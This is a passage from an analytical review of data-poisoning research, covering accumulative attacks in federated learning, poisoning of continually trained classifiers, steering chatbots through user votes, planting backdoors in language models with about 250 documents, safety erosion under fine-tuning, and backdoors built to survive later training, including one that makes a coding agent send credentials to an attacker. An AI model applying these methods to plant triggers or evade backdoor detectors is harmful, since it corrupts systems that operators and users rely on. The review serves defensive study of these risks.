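The headline figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. The attacker altered the updates directly, which gives much finer control than altering images. The server limited the size of the combined update, a defence called gradient clipping, and the result depends heavily on that limit. Without a limit, Pang and colleagues could reduce accuracy to 10.18% with a single exaggerated update and no quiet phase. When the limit was ten times tighter than in the headline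 run, the same accumulative attack left accuracy at 69.54%, and when it was a hundred times tighter, at 80.98%. Tight limits also slow down honest training, so an operator can't simply choose the tightest.

When the attacker could alter only images, the effect was much smaller. In the basic version, the clean trigger batch reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points, from 80.90% to 76.94%. The largest fall was about 11 points, or about 12 in a version that also raised the training software's momentum setting, which someone who only supplies data can't do. In a further test, the attacker altered only 10% of each batch, and the final update reduced accuracy by between 2 and 6 points.

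### What the 4.76% figure measures

Pang and colleagues calculate that the attacker poisoned only 4.76% of the data fed to the model, since the quiet phase lasted 2 epochs and followed 40 clean ones (2/42). The figure is correct, but it is easy to mistake for the share of data an attacker must supply during the attack. It holds only if the attacker altered every example in those two epochs, so in the terms of the centroid analysis, the attacker's share of incoming data was 100%.

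The percentage also depends on how long the operator trained before the attack. After 100 clean epochs instead of 40, the same two epochs would make up less than 2% of the total, but the attacker would have to do just as much work. In several tests with this longer training, accuracy still fell to about 25% or lower.

In the federated simulation, the attacker does not need to control whole batches but must know what all the other devices will send. If the server limits only the combined update, one device with that knowledge can cancel the others' contributions and substitute its own total. Pang and colleagues treated each of the 100 images in a batch as one device, so in principle the attacker needed only 1% of the devices. If the server instead limits each device's update before adding the updates together, the attacker's influence grows only with the number of devices they control.

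In both versions, the attacker sees the model's weights throughout. Starting with the first quiet update, the calculation also uses the trigger batch, so the attacker has to know or control that batch long before the model trains on it at the end. Few outsiders could meet these conditions.

Later work on federated learning also studied attacks coordinated over time. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that in earlier attacks, the effects of different rounds partly cancelled out, and proposes an attack that pushes the model in a consistent direction across rounds. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists accumulative poisoning as a topic for future research.

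### Making a model forget

Even without an attacker, incremental retraining on a new task often makes a network worse at older ones, because training on the new data overwrites weights the older tasks relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Some methods reduce it by penalising changes to the old model. Others use replay, which means storing old examples and mixing them into each new batch.

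An attacker can try to make the forgetting worse. *BrainWash* (2023) describes an attack that adds noise to the newest task's data so that performance on all the earlier tasks collapses. The attacker doesn't need to know which method the operator uses against forgetting. A more careful version is also designed to keep accuracy high on the new task, which an operator would probably check first.

BrainWash requires access to the trained model. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, examined what a data supplier could do without that access. Their attacker controls the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. In the version they call BAIT, the attacker blurs every image in half of the task's classes, so the network learns to rely on blur rather than the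 objects in the pictures.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with the attack on the third task. Each entry gives the final accuracy without the attack, then with it.

| Training method | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data at once | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% | 93.1% → 83.8% |
| One task at a time, keeping the new model's outputs close to the old one's | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% | 60.5% → 46.0% |
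| One task at a time, protecting the weights that mattered most before | 11.6% → 3.7% | 24.0% → 24.9% | 18.2% → 14.8% |
| One task at a time, with 2,000 stored images | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% | 79.1% → 71.3% |

When the network trained on all the data at once, the blurred images lowered performance only on their own task. When it learned one task at a time with the method in the second row, the same images lowered performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones, although the attacker had not tampered with either. The third method did so badly even without an attack that its results are weak evidence of how much the attack matters in practice.

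Replay stopped the damage from spreading. Pawlak and colleagues point out that their experiment favours replay, because an attacker who poisons only one task leaves all the stored examples clean. An attacker who poisoned the training data repeatedly could contaminate those examples too. *Amnesia* (2026) describes an attack aimed at replay.

Single-task poisoning also needs nearly all of the relevant data. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, blurring 80% of the images in half the task's classes did far less damage than blurring all of them. Mild blur had almost no effect beyond the poisoned task. The attack is therefore a bigger concern when one supplier delivers a complete batch than when thousands of users each contribute a little.

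If one supplier delivers the whole batch, ordinary testing may not catch the attack. When an operator sets aside part of the new data for testing, those images will be blurred too, and the model will do reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues propose measuring how much the network's internal responses change during training and comparing that with the change on a task known to be clean. With their best threshold, the method caught 85% of the attacks that blurred every class and 70% of the BAIT attacks. The BAIT test also flagged about one clean task in 45.

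Other attacks poison current data to stop a model from learning its next tasks. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes six such attacks and evaluates them in 4,480 simulations on small image collections.

### When changing the training rule cannot help

Experiments can show that particular defences fail, but not whether a better one exists. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, answer that question for methods that penalise changes to the old model. In their analysis, whether the model's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks T grows depends on how often the attacker acts, how large each alteration can be, and whether the alterations push in a consistent direction.

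They prove their negative result with a model that has only one weight. Each task supplies a noisy measurement of the correct value, and the model moves part of the way toward it:

new error = c × old error + (1 − c) × (noise + poison)

The defender chooses c, between 0 and 1, at every step. The closer c is to 1, the less the model changes. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. If the defender keeps c so close to 1 that some of the starting error never fades, the model would not converge even without an attack. If the starting error does fade, the average error approaches Δ. No choice of c avoids both outcomes, because the rule cannot distinguish a constant shift added by the attacker from a real change in the data.

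An occasional attacker's share of the data can still limit how far they push the model, as it does with the centroid detector. If the model simply averages all its measurements, as the formula allows, and the attacker adds Δ to a tenth of them, the lasting error is a tenth of Δ. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, K, the error is KΔ/T, which approaches zero over time provided Δ doesn't grow too.

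Noise that averages out to zero is less dangerous, because averaging over T tasks divides its variance by T. The attacker can cancel this reduction only by making the variance grow at least as fast as T. For noise whose variance grows more slowly, Hu and Duan derive a defence that makes the model less sensitive in the directions where noise would do the most harm.

Another proposed defence targets attacks that are rare but very large. The software compares the last two updates, removing the influence of everything before them, and looks for a sudden jump. If it finds one, it discards both updates because it can't tell which was poisoned. In a linear model where the attacker alters only the labels, the error provably still shrinks to zero. In tests on image classifiers with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected every attack. On CIFAR-100, the attacks were barely visible in the classifier's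 accuracy.

The practical version of this detector flags a score that jumps above the average of recent scores. An attacker who increased the poison slowly might raise that average too. Hu and Duan tested attacks on randomly chosen tasks, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the method would work against a gradual attack.

In the same experiments, replay did better than an undefended penalty method against rare, consistent pushes, because the stored clean examples pulled the model back. It did much worse against frequent noise designed to exploit the model's most sensitive features. An operator who adopts replay because of Pawlak and colleagues' results should not assume it protects against every kind of poisoning.

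### Whether these attacks would work in production

Most of these experiments give the attacker access that an outsider would rarely have. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) raises this objection for federated learning in a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production systems. The attacks' measured limits also support the objection beyond federated learning. The accumulative attack loses most of its effect when the attacker can alter only images, as does single-task poisoning when a fifth of the targeted images stay clean.

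Federated learning meets one of the attacker's conditions by design, since the server sends the current weights to participating devices. Controlling the updates is much harder. Suppose a server picks 1,000 out of a million phones for each round, and the attacker controls 100 of the million. Only about one round in ten would include any of the attacker's phones, usually just one. In the simulated accumulative attack, the attacker controlled 1,000 updates in a row. A server that limits each phone's contribution would leave an attacker with 100 phones very little influence.

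A company that trains a model on its own servers normally keeps the weights secret. Cursor's users could not see Composer's current weights, choose which sessions went into a batch or know what a later batch would contain, so they could not have carried out the accumulative attack as Pang and colleagues describe it. But Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, and an attacker might use a public model to plan an attack on a private model trained from it. None of the experiments described here tested that, and the two models become less alike with every round of training.

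Single-task poisoning and a constant push in one direction require the attacker to know much less. Their success depends mainly on how much of one update a single source can supply. A data vendor that delivers a whole batch could have a large enough share even if it supplies only a tiny part of the company's total data. An operator can reduce that share by limiting each source and by mixing trusted older examples into every update.

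The damage also depends on whether the operator tests a checkpoint before using it. Almost any operator who tests would reject a checkpoint whose accuracy had fallen to 27.66%, so the accumulative attack mainly threatens systems that deploy each update without testing it. An operator who does test could still mistake a 2-point fall for normal variation, or miss a loss confined to an old task that nobody tests any more.

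An insider who operates the training pipeline can read the weights, arrange the batches and see what data is coming next, so the assumptions that make these attacks unrealistic for an outsider mostly hold. But the insider could also change the training code or the reward directly, which would usually be easier than planning many inconspicuous updates.

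## Shifting a language model through user feedback and fine-tuning data

A chatbot user normally cannot see the model's weights or write its training examples, but can choose what to ask and vote on the answers. If the operator trains the model on those votes, the user's questions and votes may be enough to change what it tells other people. The effects measured so far are much larger on multiple-choice tests than on ordinary questions.

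### From a vote to a change in the weights

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer. An operator can use such votes to train a reward model, as Meta did with hearts, or to train the chatbot directly. One method of direct training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer preferred to the other. The operator can collect these pairs by showing users two answers side by side, or by using software to match an upvoted answer with a downvoted one.

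DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model for reference. For each answer, r is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 0 for every answer. The loss on a pair is:

L = −log σ(k[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2, and k sets how strongly training holds the model close to the frozen copy. Putting this loss into the basic update rule, with learning rate β, changes the weights by:

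βk σ(−km) × [∇log p(preferred) − ∇log p(rejected)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, and m is r(preferred) − r(rejected). Each pair therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This effect weakens slowly as m grows. With k = 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes ten times more likely relative to the rejected one, the multiplier in front of the brackets falls by only 11%.

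Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works with single votes. An upvote raises the probability of an answer and a downvote lowers it, again measured against a frozen copy. Neither method uses the voter's identity. Unless the operator filters or reweights the votes beforehand, 200 votes from one person count as much as one vote each from 200 people.

### What one user's votes could change

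In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The model has to produce the false statement because the training data contain its own responses, so the attacker cannot write the answer.

A simplified case shows why random choice helps. Suppose the model can give only two answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false answer in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote has an effect proportional to 1 − p, because training can add little once the model nearly always gives that answer. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and about 25 times smaller when p is 1%.

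Real models came close enough to an even split. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two small open models gave it 47% (Qwen 2.5-7B) and 68% (Zephyr-7B) of the time.

For the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of rated answers. The researchers then questioned the model without the instruction to choose at random, as another user would. They tried to plant three kinds of content:

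- the existence of an imaginary African animal called a wag
- false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index
- Python code that switches off the check on a website's security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the connection

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions answered the attacker's way | Open-ended questions answered the attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
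| Imaginary animal | 65%, up from 5% | No effect in the standard tests |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect in the standard tests |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% figure comes from a version in which the attacker ended the prompt with the plain question "What is a wag?" Without it, the rate was 51%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, so an operator relying on such a test would have seen nothing wrong.

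The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. For financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time with 10,000 ordinary examples mixed in. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights the same way, while feedback on other subjects pushes them in unrelated directions and so cancels little of the poisoned examples' effect.

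These results show that a change spread from the attacker's contrived prompts to plain questions on the same subject, but not that votes about wags would affect answers about anything else.

### The gap between multiple choice and ordinary questions

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, so the last column of the table is closer to normal use. For the animal and the news, the researchers tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with 10% to 40% of them poisoned. Each time, the model went back to its original answers when it had to write a response itself. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it produced the planted content in 16% of its answers.

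The model could learn the falsehood. When the researchers put false answers to the plain question directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The main failure was in the transfer from the random-choice prompt to the plain question.

Insecure code did transfer, and Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new fact. If so, operators should worry less about invented animals than about choices between familiar options, such as which of two software packages a coding assistant recommends.

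The training method also made a large difference. With DPO, the model chose the planted answer in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is far below KTO's 65%, although the paper calls the two methods' effects comparable. The DPO result supports little beyond the claim that the weakness is not unique to KTO.

Software assembled the attacker's 200 examples and assigned the votes, so the experiment had no account limits, spam filter or check for duplicates. A real user would need about 200 conversations built on the same idea, and a simple filter might catch them. But varying the wording did not weaken the attack, so a filter that checks only for identical prompts would be a poor defence.

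The experiment also leaves open whether the attack would work in much larger datasets, because the poisoned share never fell below about 1%. In a dataset the size of Meta's million hearts, 100 poisoned examples would be 0.01%. The experiment did not test a system that first trains a reward model on everyone's votes either.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

A much larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), also found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They followed the normal practice of training larger models on more text, so they trained the largest on 260 billion tokens.

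The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, data size and number of poisoned documents.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The actual rise was over 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but this twentyfold difference had almost no effect on the outcome.

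Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

The dataset has n examples, and b of them are poisoned. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well, so this one only summarizes their measurements and shouldn't be treated as a law.

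They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time with a trigger that made the model answer in German. Whether they fine-tuned on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with some training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs several successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and that packing the examples together reduces the number of these updates.

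### Why dilution did so little

In the centroid detector, the attacker's share of the data limits the shift, because every honest point pulls the average back. Honest data do much less to prevent a backdoor. Honest users almost never type the trigger, so their data contain almost no examples that contradict the response the attacker wants it to produce.

The fine-tuning experiment kept this advantage. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model had to refuse. These refusals help the model learn that the trigger determines whether to refuse a harmful request. The larger datasets added only harmless instructions, which neither contained the trigger nor contradicted the backdoor.

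So 250 documents, or 90 examples, may not be enough to change every behaviour. If an attacker wants a different answer to a question that thousands of honest users also ask and vote on, those votes directly oppose the attack. The attacker's share of the feedback should then matter again, though neither study tested this. The false financial news is an intermediate case, because the ordinary feedback was mostly about other subjects.

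In a smaller experiment, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. They added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled as benign, to 1,000 correctly labelled alerts. Both models then classified every malicious alert from Alice as benign. This appears to show how easily poisoned training data can shield one person from a security system, but the experiment's numbers are ambiguous.

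Both poisoned models also scored 82.7% on the general test, while one of the untrained models had scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. The poisoned models would then have missed everyone's malicious alerts, not just Alice's. The reported accuracies don't rule this out, so the experiment is weak evidence that the attack singled out one user.

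### What a fixed count means for frequent retraining

None of these studies retrained a model repeatedly on small batches of poisoned data, so everything in this part is inferred from single training jobs.

If an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, a small dataset is easier to defend. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of a 1,000-example dataset but only 0.09% of a 100,000-example one, and a person could read the whole of the smaller dataset. However, an operator who retrains often has to repeat this check every time, because the attacker needs to succeed only once.

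The attacker might also split the examples across rounds. Whether that works should depend on what the operator carries over from one round to the next.

Some operators keep all their old data and retrain from the same base model each round. If an attacker adds 10 poisoned examples per round, the ninth dataset contains 90. The ninth job is then much like the single jobs that Souly and colleagues ran, so it is reasonable to expect a similar result. An operator who checks only the new data in each round would see at most 10 poisoned examples at a time.

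Other operators continue from the last checkpoint and train only on new data. The poison then has to accumulate in the weights, and the evidence is mixed on whether it survives the clean training in between. In one set of tests on a partly trained model, poisoned batches were about as effective per example when they came every fifth step as when they came every step, so short gaps barely weakened the attack. But when the researchers put all the poison at the start of a fine-tuning job, the harmless examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. A gap between two retraining rounds could resemble either case, depending on how much clean training it contains.

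Frequent rounds would matter a great deal if their effects accumulated. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, three poisoned examples per round would add up to 99 in a week, more than the 90 that were enough for GPT-3.5-turbo. This comparison shows only how quickly small contributions add up, because Composer learns from rewards on billions of tokens, not from a few thousand written examples. The number of poisoned examples needed to change its behaviour is unknown.

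### Safety lost through harmless updates

Researchers have measured how changes accumulate over several fine-tuning jobs, but not with an attacker involved. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on unrelated, harmless material can weaken this behaviour.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in a row, with 5,000 examples for each. After each subject, they calculated a safety score out of 100 by averaging the results of three tests: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free it is of social bias. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 91.4.

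| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples mixed in | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Meanwhile, the model appeared to improve. Over the first three subjects, its average score on those subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. The order of the subjects made little difference to safety, as ordinary fine-tuning left the safety score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. The safety score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a different open model, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 on the same three subjects.

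The fall in the combined score from 91.4 to 24.9 deserves some caution, because lost refusals alone could not have caused it. The truthfulness and bias scores must have averaged at least 87 at the start and, even if the model no longer refused anything, at most 37 at the end. Training on medical and legal questions would have had to severely damage the model's general behaviour, not just its refusals. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly on larger and newer models.

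Other papers report the same general effect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of sentences, or code. Adding harmful examples to the data made the problem worse. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of safety as a property of fine-tuning itself, since it occurs without hostile data.

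An attacker could try to exploit this by supplying harmless-looking examples that do a lot of damage. Filters for toxic content would not help much. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that they can remove openly harmful examples but tend to miss innocent ones that weaken safety.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call such a change "safety alignment drift" and distinguish it from a backdoor because it needs no trigger. In their tests, fine-tuning on purely harmless examples weakened the safety of models that had learned to follow instructions. They also found that the success of an attack depends heavily on the model, so results from one model family are a poor guide to another. Other researchers had reported that one type of backdoor spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but it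 failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

### Slowing the erosion

Guo, Wu and Yiu designed SafeAnchor to reduce the damage from each update. The method first runs the model on 500 examples of safe behaviour and finds the directions of weight change that affect that behaviour most. If the columns of a matrix V represent those directions, the software replaces each training gradient g with:

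g − VVᵀg

This removes the part of the update that would alter safe behaviour. Removing that part entirely made the model worse at learning new subjects, so the full method keeps some of it in layers where safety depends less on the weights. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and it gives the model extra safety training if its refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original.

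The last column of the table shows that this helps a lot but does not stop the decline. No single update caused a loss of more than 2.7 points, but the total loss after five was 9.8. An operator who compared each version with the previous one (a rolling baseline) and allowed a loss of 3 points would have approved all five updates. The same limit measured from the original model (a fixed baseline) would have stopped the second update.

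*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes a defence that uses the released model as a fixed baseline during fine-tuning. The software records the released model's safe responses to a set of harmful inputs. It then checks whether each candidate update makes those responses less likely than they were in the released model, rather than at the previous training step. It also checks that the model does not start refusing harmless requests. The operator has to supply the harmful inputs, so the method can protect only the kinds of behaviour that those inputs bring out.

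### How much direct evidence there is

There is little direct evidence that an attacker can steer a large language model gradually over many rounds of retraining. Hillel and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, and Karlsen and Eilertsen each delivered their poison within a single training job. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied several rounds, but the attacker acted only before the model's release and every later round was clean. Guo and colleagues measured accumulation over five rounds, but without an attacker.

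The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one model the same 100 poisoned examples, either all at once or 10 at a time over ten rounds, and vary the amount of clean data between rounds. They could then repeat it with votes instead of written examples. This would show whether limiting each user's contribution per round is enough, or whether the operator also has to limit the total over months.

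Deployed systems provide some evidence, but the two best-known cases are inconclusive. Votes from ordinary users probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but no attacker was involved.

Users attacked Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which NIST describes as updating in real time. But a chatbot can do that by storing users' phrases and repeating them later, without any change to its weights. It is unclear from NIST's description whether Tay's weights changed, so the case is weak evidence about what users' messages can do to a model's weights. It is still good evidence that users will try to corrupt a system that learns from them.

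## Whether later clean updates remove a planted behaviour

Retraining on clean data can remove a backdoor that the operator never knew about, leave it working, or weaken it just enough for a detector to miss it. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) gives the most encouraging evidence, from repeatedly updated image classifiers.

### Backdoors that faded

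They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned each network 15 times on new images. To imitate changing conditions, they rotated the digits by a further 4 degrees before each update and gradually shifted the colours in CIFAR-10. Without any updates, the digit classifier's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46%.

Li and colleagues tested three types of trigger, from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole image. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data once, either before release or in the first update, and knew nothing about the model's weights. All three types of backdoor weakened as the clean updates continued. Those planted in an update usually faded sooner than those planted in the original training data.

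Larger learning rates sped this up. When the researchers raised a constant rate from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived even one clean update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 15 updates fell from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raised the rate from zero to 0.5 and lowered it again within each update kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91%, and in most tests one such update removed the backdoor.

Li and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed once it worked on no more than half of the triggered pictures. A backdoor that still worked on 40% of them would therefore count as removed, though it might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

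They also prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Training on clean data then leads to the same weights, whatever weights it starts from. In the simplest case, the bound on the number of steps is proportional to s/d, where s is the poisoned share of the original data and d is how close the operator wants to get to those weights. But a neural network's loss has many low points, so a model that starts with a backdoor can settle in one that keeps it.

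According to the theory's formula, a larger poisoned share should always take longer to undo. In the experiments on networks, however, more poison made the backdoor last longer only up to a point, after which survival fell to zero. Li and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

Fading also made the backdoors harder to detect. Two standard detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, flagged all three types of backdoor in the original CIFAR-10 models. After one clean update, detection failed for five of the six combinations of detector and backdoor. Both detectors look for a trigger that works almost every time, and these triggers no longer did. Making the detectors more sensitive led them to flag clean models at some settings. An operator who waits several rounds before scanning may therefore miss a backdoor that an immediate scan would have caught.

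### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for what one clean update does. Let the backdoor loss measure how badly the model produces the attacker's response when the trigger appears, so that a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. After a clean update with learning rate β, it changes by approximately:

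−β g(backdoor) · g(clean)

As in the accumulative attack, the effect of a clean update depends on the sign of the inner product of the backdoor-loss and clean-loss gradients. The update weakens the backdoor if the product is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero.

Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so clean updates can weaken a backdoor only by changing weights that it shares with ordinary tasks. Larger changes in the data should therefore weaken it more, because they force the model to change more of its weights. Li and colleagues found that backdoors did fade faster when the pictures drifted faster.

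The evidence is divided on whether a backdoor is more likely to survive clean fine-tuning when it has little in common with the new data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that survived up to ten passes of clean fine-tuning, and attributes this to how different its trigger instruction was from the new data. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary programming tasks removed backdoors that also had little in common with the new data. That experiment used a strict measure of whether a backdoor still worked, so a damaged backdoor that still did some harm could have counted as removed. Even so, unrelated training can evidently disturb a backdoor, so being unlike the new data doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive.

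The formula also covers only one small step. Both gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict where thousands of updates will lead.

### Backdoors designed to last

Unlike Li and colleagues' attacker, the one in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) tried to protect the backdoor from later training. Guo and colleagues trained image classifiers on five or ten tasks in sequence, using six methods to keep them from forgetting earlier tasks. The attacker controlled the training of one task, and all later tasks were clean.

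In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the network learned four clean tasks after the poisoned one. Three ordinary types of backdoor worked 73% to 75% of the time, averaged over all five tasks, and their success fell significantly as training went on. Guo and colleagues' backdoor averaged 90% and stayed roughly constant. On a ten-task digit-recognition test, the success rate of their backdoors fell by less than 1.4 percentage points per task on average. In a language model that learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten stages, their backdoor still worked 85% of the time at the end.

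These backdoors lasted because they relied on the parts of the network that later training changed least. Guo and colleagues compared 200 neurons that mattered for the first task with 200 random ones. After four more tasks, the important neurons' weights had changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones' by 0.36. When they placed the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the next task. Any two tasks shared at most 6.4% of the neurons they relied on, so training on a new task had little effect on most of the old task's neurons.

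The attacker had to change how the network trained on a whole task, which requires far more access than only supplying data. An insider or the supplier of a pretrained model could do this, but an ordinary user could not.

Cui and colleagues gave their attacker similar power over a language model before its release, but no control afterwards. The backdoor made three small models refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in a film review. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, as a cautious user might, then on mathematics and programming. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent at release, after the clean reviews, and after the mathematics and programming.

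| Model | Trigger chosen for initial success | Direct edit to the weights | Trigger aligned with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 → 91 → 15 | 69 → 48 → 51 | 100 → 100 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 → 4 → 17 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 100 → 77 → 29 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

In the last column, the attacker chose a trigger whose gradient pointed in a similar direction to the clean task's, so clean training tended to maintain the backdoor, as the formula predicts. The middle column illustrates that a high initial success rate is a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives. The edited backdoors worked only about half the time at release, but two rounds of training hardly affected most of them.

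In the first column, the success rate on the 1.5B model fell to 4% after training on the clean reviews, then rose to 17% after training on mathematics and programming. An operator who tested for the trigger after the first round might have considered the problem solved.

### Agents trained by imitation and then by reward

Zhan and colleagues tested larger models in a setting closer to current practice, where a developer takes a programming model from an outside supplier and trains it to work as an agent that edits files and runs commands. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of successful work and then uses reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which went through a broadly similar sequence, as an example of the practice, not as a compromised model.

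The supplier had planted a backdoor that made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker whenever it read a certain comment in the code. Before the developer's training, the ordinary version of the backdoor worked every time. The developer then made 3,000 fine-tuning updates and 150 reinforcement-learning updates, all on clean tasks. The table shows the backdoor's success rate on 100 test cases after each stage, for both the ordinary version and one that the attacker had trained further to make it last.

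| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor trained to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. In a second test, which placed the trigger earlier in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is a difference of six test cases, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether such increases would recur.

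The second stage, reinforcement learning, used a hundredth of the first stage's learning rate and a twentieth as many updates, so it had far less opportunity to change the weights. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning inherently leaves backdoors intact. A company that runs reinforcement learning for months might see a different result.

More fine-tuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate substantially only when the data changed. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced it from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. This is probably because a model that already fits its examples well has small gradients on them, so repeating them changes little. But the comparison can't show that novelty alone caused the larger drop, because the new examples were failed attempts at programming tasks while the old ones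 were successes, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remained useful.

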